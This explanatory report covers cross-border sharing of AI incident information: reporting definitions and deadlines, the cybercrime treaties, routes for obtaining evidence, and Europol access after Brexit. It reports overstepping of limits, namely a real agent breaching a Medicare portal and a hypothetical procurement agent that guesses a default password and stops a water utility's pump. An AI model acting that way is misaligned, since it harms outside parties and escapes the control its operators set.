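# Sharing AI incident reports and threat intelligence across borders when jurisdictions fragment

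## What is shared, who holds it, and how jurisdictions fragment

In cross-border sharing of AI incident information, people in different countries exchange what they know about harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused, and about who is misusing such systems and how. This sharing is needed because AI services cross borders more easily than the laws that govern them. A company may build and run a model in one country (the home state) while the harm falls on a patient or a government office in another (the affected state). The company then has the records that explain the event, but the victims and the authority to protect them are in the affected state.

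Aviation and nuclear power have had international arrangements for sharing incident reports for decades, but AI has few. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) identified only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California followed that autumn with SB 53, which applies to developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the European and Californian rules cover only the most serious cases. Nobody has yet built the means to collect and distribute the data at scale. This is harder when jurisdictions fragment, meaning that countries that need each other's information no longer share rules, institutions,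 legal permission or trust.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The closest thing to common definitions comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and legally protected interests such as labour rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss, which could have caused harm but did not, is therefore a hazard and not an incident. The paper also defines a "serious" incident, such as one that involves a death, but leaves each jurisdiction to decide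 what counts as serious. The OECD has since built a common reporting framework on these definitions.

Wei and Heim, by contrast, count near misses as incidents. In a hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A country that collected only cases of actual harm would have missed about four-fifths of those reports, and with them most of the chances to fix a fault before it hurt someone. Two countries that used different definitions would also send each other very different totals for identical events.

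Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, as when a gang has a model write its extortion letters. A malfunction is harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, such as an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. The OECD definition covers both. California's legislature named them separately in the findings of SB 53, writing that large models pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Who needs a warning depends on which occurred. After misuse, other developers and the police need to know how to recognise the culprit, who can lose one account and move to another company's model. After a malfunction, there may be no culprit, and the people to warn are those who run the same system. The company whose product failed holds most of the evidence.

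### Four kinds of information

A single server log can be part of an incident report to an authority, threat intelligence for other defenders, the basis of a vulnerability disclosure to whoever can fix the flaw, or evidence in a prosecution. Different rules apply to each use, which is one reason people confuse them.

| What passes | Who usually holds it | Who needs it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
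| Incident report | The developer, or whoever runs the system | A regulator or other public authority | Within a legal deadline, often between one and 15 days |
| Threat intelligence | Developers, security companies, national response teams | Anyone the same attacker may target next | Hours or days, before the attacker changes methods |
| Vulnerability disclosure | Whoever finds the flaw, often an outside researcher | The maker of the software or model, then its users | Before attackers find the flaw, and in confidence until a fix exists |
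| Evidence for a prosecution | Companies with account records and logs | Police, prosecutors and courts | Before the holder deletes the records; the case itself may take years |

Incident reports have the most exact timetables. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, sets deadlines that begin when a developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The first report gives the dates, harm, victims and chain of events as far as the developer knows them. A final report, with a root cause analysis, follows within 60 days of the incident's resolution. SB 53 allows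 15 days for a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Threat intelligence is shared differently from incident reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, explains the difference in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A company reports an incident to an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is continuous, goes in all directions and depends on trust. The Forum warns that if companies must report to a regulator any attack they describe to their peers, they will describe fewer attacks. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but such a rule would give companies a real incentive to share less.

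Wei and Heim distinguish flaws from incidents because a vulnerability can exist for years without causing one. They add that programmers can usually patch a hole in ordinary software, but a model's harmful tendencies are probabilistic, and its developer may be unable to remove them cleanly. McGregor recommends starting with AI security incidents because governments have long experience with security flaws, whereas data on harm exposes powerful companies to lawsuits and is politically much harder to collect.

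Evidence has to meet the strictest standard because a defendant can challenge it. A security team will act on a plausible tip about a suspicious account, but a court wants to know who copied the log, when, and under what authority. States usually get evidence from abroad through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure for asking another state to obtain it for a criminal case.

### The five steps of a report

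A warning helps a foreign victim only after five steps: someone detects the event, decides to report it, and sends the information across a border, and then the right office receives it and acts. Suppose a company in Canada runs an AI agent that buys spare parts for factories. One Friday night, the agent can't get a price from a supplier in Chile, so it tries a default password and ends up in the control network of a water utility, and a pump stops for twenty minutes.

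Detection is already difficult because each side has only part of the evidence. The utility's staff see a strange login and a stopped pump, while the company's logs show what the agent typed but nothing about the pump. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which tried out reporting criteria on ten real and structured incidents, describes a class of events like this, in which the developer sees the trigger and the harm happens outside its systems. Early signs are also often dispersed and "easily lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. At the Canadian company, an engineer happens to read the logs on Monday and notices the login.

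The company must decide whether to disclose the event. Its lawyers check whether it meets a reporting threshold, the level of harm or risk above which a law requires a report, and may well find that it doesn't. Gomez and colleagues found that, in most cases, the EU AI Act and SB 53 require a report only if harm has occurred. SB 53 defines large-scale harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and they found that these thresholds leave out many incidents. A breach that affected 10,000 users and did documented psychological harm could fall below both. Losing a pump for twenty minutes, with nobody hurt, would probably not require a report. Suppose the company decides to disclose the event anyway.

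It knows nobody at the utility, so it writes to a cybersecurity agency in its own country. That agency has to check whether it can send a report containing a company's name and logs abroad, which is not always allowed. SB 53 expressly lets California's officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments.

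The agency gets its clearance and emails a Chilean ministry that deals with consumer technology, where the message sits in a shared inbox until Thursday. The delay would have been avoided if Chile had a point of contact, a named office that receives and answers warnings from abroad, ideally with staff on duty at all hours. Wei and Heim describe a similar service within the United States, the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of anything from ecological damage to railway accidents and passes each to the responsible agency. People can therefore report an incident without knowing which agency handles it.

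On Thursday an official forwards the message to Chile's national computer emergency response team (CERT). Its staff telephone the utility, have the password changed and look for other utilities with the same equipment. They can do this because they have the people and the training. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. If any of the five steps fails, the utility's default password stays in place.

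### Four forms of fragmentation

Rules and definitions may differ between jurisdictions and within them. A developer that has signed the European code must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, within five days, whereas SB 53 requires a report of the same theft only if harm such as death or bodily injury follows. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, as Wei and Heim describe it, has companies report "illegal content" instead. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) adds that the split between the EU, the United States and China creates pressure to keep data within national borders. The EU has also postponed the obligations for many high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Within the United States, Wei and Heim count at least 45 cyber incident reporting requirements across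 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates.

Legal permission to share may end. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share cyber threat data, lapsed in the autumn of 2025 when Congress did not renew it in time.

A member may leave a shared institution, or the others may expel it. When Britain left the European Union, its police lost direct access to the databases of Europol, the Union's police agency.

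Finally, rivals may withhold information they could lawfully share. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Microsoft restricted the advance warnings about software flaws it gives to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments, which would include China.

These conditions need different fixes. Officials can map one country's definitions onto another's, and a parliament can renew a law quickly. A former member needs a new agreement with the institution, which may not make it a priority. Rivalry is the hardest to fix, because a state or company that distrusts the recipient will withhold information even where the forms match and the law allows sharing.

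### Reasons for withholding

Most accounts put liability first. McGregor explains companies' worry that a plaintiff's lawyer could use a detailed, honest record of how a product hurt someone, and that a court may order them to hand it over. He cites a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable, while about two thousand similar suits were pending. Some people in the field think this fear is overdone. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, one critic of broad mandates says reporting could lead to litigation, but an analyst at the Future Society, a non-profit, replies that a well-designed system reduces the risk because companies in court must show that they acted reasonably.

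What companies will report depends partly on how the recipient plans to use it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists both early warning for authorities and accountability for providers among the aims of serious incident reporting. Wei and Heim found that few systems in practice are meant both to learn from incidents and to hold companies to account, because companies that expect to be fined for what they disclose will not volunteer much. The common remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use good-faith reports against the reporter in specified ways. Under the one for American aviation, crews report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and the regulator mostly cannot use their reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway system modelled on it attracted 23 of about 800 companies, so a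 safe harbour alone is evidently not enough to get companies to take part.

Trade secrets are a bigger concern in AI than in aviation. A full account of why a model misbehaved may reveal how its developer trained it or what safeguards surround it, which competitors would like to know. Privacy can be just as strong a reason not to disclose, because the logs that show misuse contain users' conversations and sometimes victims' medical or financial details. The European code therefore has developers redact whatever other EU law protects, but a redacted name or address may be the detail that would have let a defender abroad recognise the attacker.

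A live investigation can also justify delaying a warning. Police watching a suspect's account may ask the company not to warn other targets yet, because a warning could reach the suspect. The delay harms the people the suspect attacks in the meantime.

Recipients may also exploit the information, a risk that led Microsoft to restrict what it shares with some Chinese firms. The company tells security vendors around the world about flaws before the public learns of them, so that they can prepare defences. Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft notified vendors of flaws in its SharePoint servers on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025, and first saw attempts to exploit those flaws on 7 July. Several experts suspected that a recipient had leaked the information. Beijing denied any part in the hacking, and Microsoft would not discuss the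 state of its investigation. Microsoft stopped giving several Chinese firms "proof of concept" code, which imitates a real attack. Hackers can turn such code into a weapon, but defenders also use it to test and harden their systems quickly, so the restriction also deprived the honest firms of a defensive tool.

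## How the cybercrime treaties move evidence between countries

Governments have written far more law about passing evidence to foreign prosecutors than about warning foreign victims. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, reported in *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* (2026) that over half of all criminal investigations now include a request for electronic evidence from abroad. Such evidence includes an AI company's account records and chat logs. Two treaties deal with these requests: the Budapest Convention of 2001, which has 82 parties, and the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which is not yet in force.

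### What the Budapest Convention provides

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) is usually called the Budapest Convention, after the city where states signed it. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation, separate from the EU and larger. The convention's parties agree to treat the same acts as crimes, including computer fraud and breaking into computers. They also give their police certain powers over data and use those powers on one another's behalf. A party can ask for electronic evidence of any criminal offence, so the treaty covers a murder suspect's emails as well as evidence of computer crime.

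Police usually start by having data preserved, because companies routinely delete logs. Each party must be able to order whoever holds specific data to keep it intact for up to 90 days, and can make the order renewable. A foreign state can request the same by describing the offence and the data and stating that it will send a formal request for the data later. The receiving state must then have the data kept for at least 60 days and, once the formal request arrives, until it decides on that request. At this stage it generally cannot require dual criminality, meaning that the act is a crime in both countries.

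Preserved data stays with the company until police obtain a production order. With such an order, a state can make any person or company on its territory hand over data they hold. It can also order a provider that offers services there to supply subscriber information, such as a customer's name, address and payment details. For most other data held abroad, police need mutual legal assistance.

Those requests normally pass between central authorities that each party designates. Where no other assistance treaty applies, the convention lets a state refuse if it considers the offence political, or if it believes helping would harm its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests". (Ordre public is a legal term for a country's fundamental principles.) Those words are broad enough to justify almost any refusal, but the state must first consider granting part of the request,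 and must give reasons if it refuses. It may also postpone its answer to protect its own investigations.

A state may also share information without being asked, if it comes from the state's own investigations and might help another party start or pursue a case. "Spontaneous information", the convention's term for this, is the closest thing in the treaty to a warning. Each party must keep a point of contact available at all hours, with trained staff who can give technical advice and help preserve data or find suspects.

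### How long requests take

The best-known measurement of how long countries take to answer requests for evidence comes from the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *The mutual legal assistance provisions of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2014), in which the treaty's member states assessed their own performance. They concluded that response times of six to 24 months "appear to be the norm", and that investigators abandoned many requests and the investigations that depended on them. Requests were often incomplete or too broad, or failed to meet the other country's legal requirements, and translation added cost and delay. Most states had no statistics on these requests, so the range reflects officials' experience rather than a count of cases.

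The few national figures available show that the work is unevenly divided. Turkey sent 364 requests for data in 2012 and received 11, while the United States reported receiving hundreds. A country where the big online companies are based has to process other countries' requests, and many of the leading AI developers are also American.

Police avoid the formal procedure when they can. The committee estimated that they shared data informally between 10 and 50 times as often as they used mutual legal assistance, although courts often cannot accept data obtained informally. Countries varied widely in how often they shared information without being asked. Germany reported doing so daily and the United States "all the time", but France, Japan and the Netherlands did so rarely or never. The committee judged the treaty provision for such sharing underused and the role of the round-the-clock contact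 points in mutual legal assistance "too limited".

In July 2026, judicial authorities inside and outside the EU still described mutual legal assistance as often too slow and complex, with a risk that evidence would disappear in the meantime, according to Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026). Many investigators now ask the company that holds the data directly, and it may answer voluntarily where the law allows. Europol and Eurojust counted 303,289 requests from EU authorities to a sample of service providers in 2024, about three and a half times the 2018 figure. Some 76% succeeded, the highest rate since the series began. Emergency requests rose by 32% in a year, to 28,608. Google and Meta received 82% of the total, which means much of Europe's access to foreign evidence depends on those companies' staff and policies.

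### One request by four routes

Suppose a gang locks the files of a hospital in Lisbon, and the police discover that the gang used an AI model to write its ransom letters. The model's developer is in California and has a legal representative in Dublin. The police want the account holder's name and payment details, the login records, and the conversations in which the gang drafted the letters.

| Route | Who receives the request or order | Time allowed | Can the Lisbon police use it in December 2026? |
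|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | The US Department of Justice | No fixed limit; typically six to 24 months in the 2014 assessment | Yes |
| Second Additional Protocol | The company, for subscriber information only | 30 days, then enforcement through the US government | No, it is not in force |
| US CLOUD Act agreement | The company | Set by the order; seven days by default under a British statute | No, but British police could |
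| EU e-Evidence Regulation | The company's representative in Dublin | 10 days, or eight hours in an emergency | Yes, since 18 August |

Under mutual legal assistance, the detectives first have Portugal's contact point ask its American counterpart to preserve the account. A prosecutor then drafts the formal request, has it translated and sends it through Portugal's central authority to the Department of Justice in Washington. Lawyers there check it against American law, which requires probable cause to obtain the contents of messages. A US prosecutor then takes it to a judge. The company gives the data to the department, which forwards it to Lisbon. The process can take a year even without mistakes.

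The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* would avoid much of this. An authority in one country could order a provider in another to supply subscriber information, and could ask the other government for help if the provider had not complied within 30 days. The detectives would learn who paid for the account, but they would have to request the login records through the US government, on a faster timetable, and would still need mutual legal assistance to get the conversations. The protocol also provides for rapid cooperation in emergencies and for joint investigation teams. Since May 2022, 52 states have signed it, but it needs five ratifications to take effect and has four. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists the four as Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia.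 Portugal and the United States have signed but not ratified it. Eurojust's president wrote in July that prosecutors were looking forward to the protocol's introduction in August.

If the gang had attacked a hospital in Leeds, British police could have used a CLOUD Act agreement. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, a 2018 US law, lets the US government agree with another government that American companies may answer its orders directly. Britain and Australia both have such agreements. Without one, American law generally forbids the companies to give the contents of messages to a foreign government. Under the British agreement, a British judge's order can go to the California company without review by an American judge, and it can cover the conversations as well as the account details. The order must concern a serious crime and may not target an American or anyone in the United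 States. If the account holder turned out to live in Ohio, the British police would have to use mutual legal assistance instead.

The Lisbon police's best hope is the e-Evidence Regulation. According to Emerging Europe's *The EU's E-Evidence framework* (2026), it lets judicial authorities in one EU country send production and preservation orders directly to a provider in another, and it applies in every EU country except Denmark. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the 10-day and eight-hour limits as deadlines for the provider's initial response. A US company could still object that American law forbids it to hand over the conversations, and a court would then have to review the conflict.

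The regulation has been in use for less than four months, and many of the people who must apply it were not ready. In spring 2026 ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, reported that the European Commission had begun proceedings against countries that had not notified it of laws implementing the accompanying directive. Engineers were still building the computer system for sending orders. Only 8% of the law enforcement officers in Europol and Eurojust's survey were very familiar with the new rules, and 40% were not familiar with them at all. Ireland expects very many orders because many providers are likely to choose representatives there, and it is setting up an office to handle them.

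An AI company might also dispute whether these faster routes apply to it. The Budapest Convention defines a service provider as a body that enables users to communicate by computer, or one that stores or processes data for such a service or its users. A chatbot user is communicating in a sense, but not with another person. The e-Evidence Regulation also covers services that store or process data for users, but only if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot that saves every conversation probably qualifies, but a model that keeps no record and is built into other companies' products may not. Mutual legal assistance avoids the problem because a production order can reach any person or company on the state's territory.

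None of the four routes can recover data the company has already deleted. Europol and Eurojust found that investigators still lose evidence because retention periods are short or nonexistent, and that the new instruments do not address this.

### Why Russia, China and India stayed outside

A state that neither belongs to the Council of Europe nor helped draft the Budapest Convention can join only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it. According to EU Cyber Direct, a project on European cyber diplomacy, India considers the treaty discriminatory because it had no part in the drafting, although it has brought most of its own law into line with it. India also argued that the convention's mutual assistance rules were too weak to be useful.

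Its other objection was to Article 32(b), which Russia also opposed. The article lets police obtain data stored in another party's territory without asking that government, if someone with lawful authority over the data voluntarily agrees to disclose it. The treaty's supporters consider this ordinary consent, while Russia regards it as foreign police operating on its territory. Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022 and could have signed at any time, so exclusion does not explain why it never joined. China did not help draft the treaty either, and has long preferred one negotiated at the United Nations, where every state takes part.

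Russia proposed an alternative in 2017. In December 2019, the UN General Assembly passed a Russian resolution that set up a negotiating committee, as Just Security recounts. The treaty's long official title is a compromise, because Russia disliked the word "cybercrime". Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* describes the treaty as a disappointment for Moscow, which had wanted it to cover offences such as subversion and discrediting the authorities but got a treaty about hacking and fraud. Russia planned to submit it for ratification, with reservations, by the end of 2026.

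The General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, and 72 states signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime predicted that the necessary 40 ratifications "should not take long". By 4 December 2026 the convention had 96 signatures but only three ratifications (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The signatories include Britain, Australia, Canada and two-thirds of EU members, but not the United States. India signed on 25 September (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The treaty will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, which is years away at the present rate.

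Vietnam, which hosted the signing, has ratified with a declaration that makes cooperation depend on its own constitution and law, on agreements with individual states and on reciprocity. The treaty may therefore get foreign prosecutors little more help than Vietnam would have given anyway.

Countries kept joining the Budapest Convention during the UN talks, including Brazil and Nigeria, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025). The Cybercrime Convention Committee lists 14 more accessions between December 2023 and May 2026, including Rwanda, Fiji and New Zealand. As of June 2026, 13 states had invitations to join.

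### How the two treaties differ

*Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention* (Fidler, 2025) argues that the two treaties are similar in substance and that the important differences are procedural. Their lists of computer offences overlap heavily. The UN text adds grooming children, sharing intimate images without consent and laundering criminal proceeds, and omits copyright infringement.

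The UN treaty's scope for sharing evidence is narrower than Budapest's in one respect. Parties to Budapest can request electronic evidence of any offence, while the text that the United Nations (2024) approved limits requests to the treaty's own offences and to "serious crimes", which carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Because each state sets its own sentences, a government that punishes insults to its president with five years in prison could ask another state for the emails of a person who wrote such insults.

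The other government could refuse. The UN text has the same broad exception for sovereignty, security and other essential interests, and a state can also decline if the act is not a crime under its own law. Unlike Budapest, the UN text has no separate exception for political offences, but a state need not help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, sex, ethnic origin or similar characteristics. Because that clause permits refusal without requiring it, it would protect the president's critic if the request went to Norway, but not if it went to a government that also jails critics.

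The Budapest Convention requires domestic law to protect human rights adequately and police powers to be proportionate, citing the European human rights convention of 1950 and the UN covenant of 1966. The UN treaty refers to each state's obligations under international human rights law and adds that nothing in it permits the suppression of rights such as free expression. Both sets of safeguards depend on what a state has already accepted elsewhere. They differ mainly in enforcement, because Budapest parties that belong to the Council of Europe also answer to the European Court of Human Rights, while the UN treaty has no court to which a suspect could complain.

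### The dispute over human rights

Rights groups believe authoritarian governments designed the UN cybercrime convention for their own purposes. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, complains in *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* that negotiators deliberately left key definitions to be settled during implementation or in a later protocol. Many democratic governments had similar worries. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 states, warned that the draft could be "misused as a tool for acts of domestic and transnational repression", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The United States joined that statement, although its officials had helped negotiate the text.

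Supporters answer that the authoritarian governments mostly lost the negotiations. Russia, China, Iran and India pressed for many additional offences, including speech said to promote extremism, but a coalition of democracies kept those offences out of the treaty, according to Just Security. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime adds that many signatories see the treaty as a way to cooperate and build their capacity. Without it, a poorer country outside the Budapest system may have to send requests through diplomatic channels and get no answer.

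The supporters are right about the text, but the dispute over offences has already reopened. States may add a supplementary protocol, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the first proposals. China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI. It also wants to make companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services potentially liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, offences about historical content and the criminal use of AI, and would extend electronic surveillance. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain says states should first show that neither the convention nor any other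 existing instrument is adequate.

Rights groups may have little chance to object. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on how far outside organisations may take part in the conference that will oversee the treaty, including whether those organisations may mention the conduct of particular countries.

### When nobody intended the intrusion

All of these procedures begin with a suspected crime, and misuse of AI fits them easily. The gang in Lisbon committed extortion, and it makes no legal difference that a model wrote the letters. Anjum and Abdalla likewise note that the UN convention is technology-neutral and applies to acts involving AI wherever the elements of an offence are present. One of those elements is intent, which may be missing when an AI system malfunctions.

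In the earlier example, a Canadian company's purchasing agent tried a default password and stopped a pump at a Chilean water utility. Both countries are parties to the Budapest Convention. Article 2 makes it a crime to access a computer system "intentionally" and "without right", and the UN treaty has the same two conditions. The agent had no right to enter the utility's network, but no person meant it to do so. The customer wanted the price of a spare part, and the engineers wanted an agent that could find prices. Even if the agent sought access deliberately in some sense, it cannot be a defendant, because criminal law applies to people and organisations.

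A prosecutor could look for intent in the decision to release the agent, for example if the engineers had watched it guess passwords in testing and shipped it anyway. The Budapest Convention leaves the meaning of "intentionally" to national law. In Germany and some other countries, a person who foresees a result and accepts it can count as having intended it. The British offence of unauthorised access requires an intention to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised, which would be much harder to prove against the engineers. The same release could therefore be a crime in one country and lawful in another, and the second country could refuse to hand over the evidence where dual criminality is a condition.

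Corporate liability does not solve the problem either. Under Article 12, a company can be liable when poor supervision by its managers made a crime possible, but only if a "natural person" acting under the company's authority committed the crime for the company's benefit. An employee who breaks into a competitor's network meets that condition, but an AI agent does not, however poorly the company supervises it.

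The treaties still help at the start. When the pump stops, Chilean police know only that someone entered the network with a default password, which is reason enough to suspect a crime. They can open an investigation and ask Canada to preserve the company's logs, a request that generally does not require dual criminality. If the logs then show that nobody directed the agent, the police lose their case for unlawful access and their basis for further requests. They might continue under a different law, such as one against negligently endangering a water supply. Budapest would allow requests under that law because it covers evidence of any offence, whereas the UN treaty would require the offence to carry a possible sentence of at least four years. Canada might still refuse if it had no comparable offence.

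States could create an offence of negligently operating an AI agent. That would give police in the affected state a firmer basis for requests, and it might make developers more careful. But it would also make the company a suspect as soon as it noticed the strange login, when the utility most needs it to speak up. The Chinese and Russian proposals, as Anjum and Abdalla describe them, concern deliberate wrongdoing and do not address this problem.

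Even if Canada grants the request, the logs may not reach the people who could prevent the next accident. Under the convention's default rules, Canada can require Chile to use them only for the investigation named in the request. Chile's prosecutors would then need Canada's consent to give the full record of what the agent did to the water regulator for its own inquiry. The provision on unrequested information would not help either if Canadian police never opened their own investigation.

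## Europol access after Denmark and Britain left

The cybercrime treaties help police who already know which country to ask. A detective often has only a phone number or a payment address, and wants to find out whether any force in Europe has come across it. Europol exists largely to answer that question. Denmark lost its membership in 2017 and Britain in 2020, and both had to find another way to get that information.

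### What Europol does with data

Europol collects what national police forces send it, looks for connections between their cases and tells the forces concerned. It cannot arrest anyone. Each member state runs a national unit, which is the main link between its police and the agency. Member states also post liaison officers to The Hague, where a Spanish officer who urgently needs something from Poland can ask a Polish officer down the corridor.

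Messages travel through SIENA, the Secure Information Exchange Network Application, which connects Europol, national forces and some outside partners. A SIENA message goes to chosen recipients, like an email, whereas forces put information in the databases for others to find later. The Europol Information System holds details of suspects, convicted people and objects such as phones and cars. Separate analysis files hold more material on particular kinds of crime, and Europol's analysts search them for links.

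A police force that supplies data to Europol decides what others may use it for, who may see it and when Europol must erase it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a plan to replace Europol's founding law, would keep this rule and calls it a core enabler of cooperation. A common compromise is the "hit/no-hit" search, in which the searcher learns only whether a match exists and must ask for the details. This lets a force reveal that it has information about a suspect without opening its file to everyone.

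The databases contain only what police send. An evaluation for the European Commission, covering 2017 to 2024, found persistent gaps, partly because member states contribute unevenly. So even a member state's search can miss information that a neighbouring police force holds.

### Searching and asking

Police in Europol member countries can search the Europol Information System themselves, while police elsewhere must ask Europol to do it. Suppose the gang that locked the hospital's files in Lisbon also attacks clinics in Aarhus and Leeds, and gives the same email address in all three ransom notes. In Lisbon, an officer with access types in the address and sees within seconds whether another force has recorded it. A detective in Aarhus sends a request through Denmark's national unit to Danish-speaking staff at Europol, who run the search and report back. A detective in Leeds goes through Britain's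 National Crime Agency (NCA), whose liaison officers in The Hague ask Europol to check.

All three may get the same answer, though the second and third will wait longer for it. The greater loss may be the searches that police never make. An officer who can search in seconds can run every number in a seized phone, but if each search takes a form and a colleague's time, he will ask only about the few that already look suspicious, and may miss an unexpected connection to one of the others. Mediated access has some advantages, since a specialist in The Hague may know where else to look and can refuse speculative requests. But it works best for police who already suspect what they will find. A shared register of AI incidents would create the same problem for regulators outside it, who could ask about failures they had noticed but could not look through other countries' reports for failures they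 had missed.

### Denmark's agreement

Denmark is still in the EU, and its police belonged to Europol from the start. But in the early 1990s it negotiated an opt-out from EU law on justice and home affairs. This did not affect Europol until 2016, when the EU adopted a new Europol Regulation and the opt-out excluded Denmark from it. The Danish government had expected this and asked voters to replace the blanket opt-out with a right to join such laws one at a time. On 3 December 2015, voters rejected the change by 53% to 47%. The Danish People's Party, which campaigned for a No, had argued that Denmark could stay close to Europol through a separate agreement.

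Denmark signed a cooperation agreement with Europol just before the Europol Regulation began to apply on 1 May 2017. It kept its liaison officers and its use of SIENA, Europol's secure messaging network, and has a non-voting observer on Europol's management board. Danish police can no longer search Europol's databases directly, so Danish-speaking staff at Europol, on duty day and night, enter Danish data and run searches for them.

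In return, Denmark had to stay in the Schengen area, the group of European countries without border checks between them. It also had to apply the EU's data-protection rules for police and accept the authority of the EU's Court of Justice and its data protection supervisor in these matters. Danish voters had rejected more EU justice law, but Denmark had to accept some of it to get this second-best arrangement. Staying in Schengen also let Denmark keep access to the Schengen Information System, a separate database. Losing that database caused Britain more trouble than anything that happened at Europol.

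### What Britain kept and lost

Britain's terms are in Part Three of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which it reached with the EU on 24 December 2020, a week before its access would have ended. The House of Lords European Union Committee's *Beyond Brexit* (2021) examined the agreement in its first weeks. *UK-EU Law Enforcement and Judicial Cooperation in Criminal Matters* (Davies and Carrapico, 2024), a study for the Scottish Parliament, looked at how it had worked since.

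| Information or role | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| DNA profiles and fingerprints | Kept, with automated comparison |
| Air passenger records | Kept, but Britain must normally delete them once the passenger leaves |
| Criminal records | Kept for EU citizens, with 20 days to answer a request instead of 10 |
| Vehicle registrations | In the agreement, but Britain was not yet sharing them in September 2024 |
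| Liaison officers at Europol | Kept |
| Europol Information System and analysis files | Lost |
| Intelligence in SIENA | Kept, except some that only EU members may see |
| Seat on Europol's management board | Lost |
| Schengen Information System | Lost |

Officials told the Lords that the changes at Europol were small. Steve Rodhouse, then director general of operations at the NCA, said that "very little will change" and that the volume, speed and quality of the intelligence Britain shared through the agency had not deteriorated. He was also not worried about the longer deadline for criminal records, because replies had taken six days on average and he expected that to continue. But he added "so we will see", as he was speaking 25 days after the new rules began.

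The House of Lords European Union Committee compared Britain's new relationship with Europol to those of the United States and Canada. Academic witnesses regretted the loss of influence more than the loss of data, because British police had done much to shape Europol's way of working, in which police use intelligence to decide where to send officers. By 2024, Davies and Carrapico had found practical losses too. British officers could no longer take jobs in Europol's operational centre, through which all its intelligence passes, and Britain could join a joint investigation team but not start one. Some EU countries' laws now required formal requests for help that police forces used to give each other directly, which could delay British investigations.

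### From seconds to hours

The Schengen Information System is a shared list of people and objects that police should look out for, such as fugitives, missing children and stolen cars. British police checked it 603 million times in 2019, or about 19 times a second, according to evidence cited by the House of Lords European Union Committee. The number was so high because Britain had built the system into its own police computers, so a routine check of a name or number plate also searched the European list. The figure therefore shows how easy searching was, but it doesn't measure how often a search caught anyone.

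When access ended, Britain had to delete the Schengen data it held, roughly 40,000 alerts. Its police turned to Interpol, whose I-24/7 network gives about 190 countries access to shared databases. Assistant Chief Constable Ayling told the Lords that the network "falls a long way short" of the Schengen system but was enough for the police to do their job.

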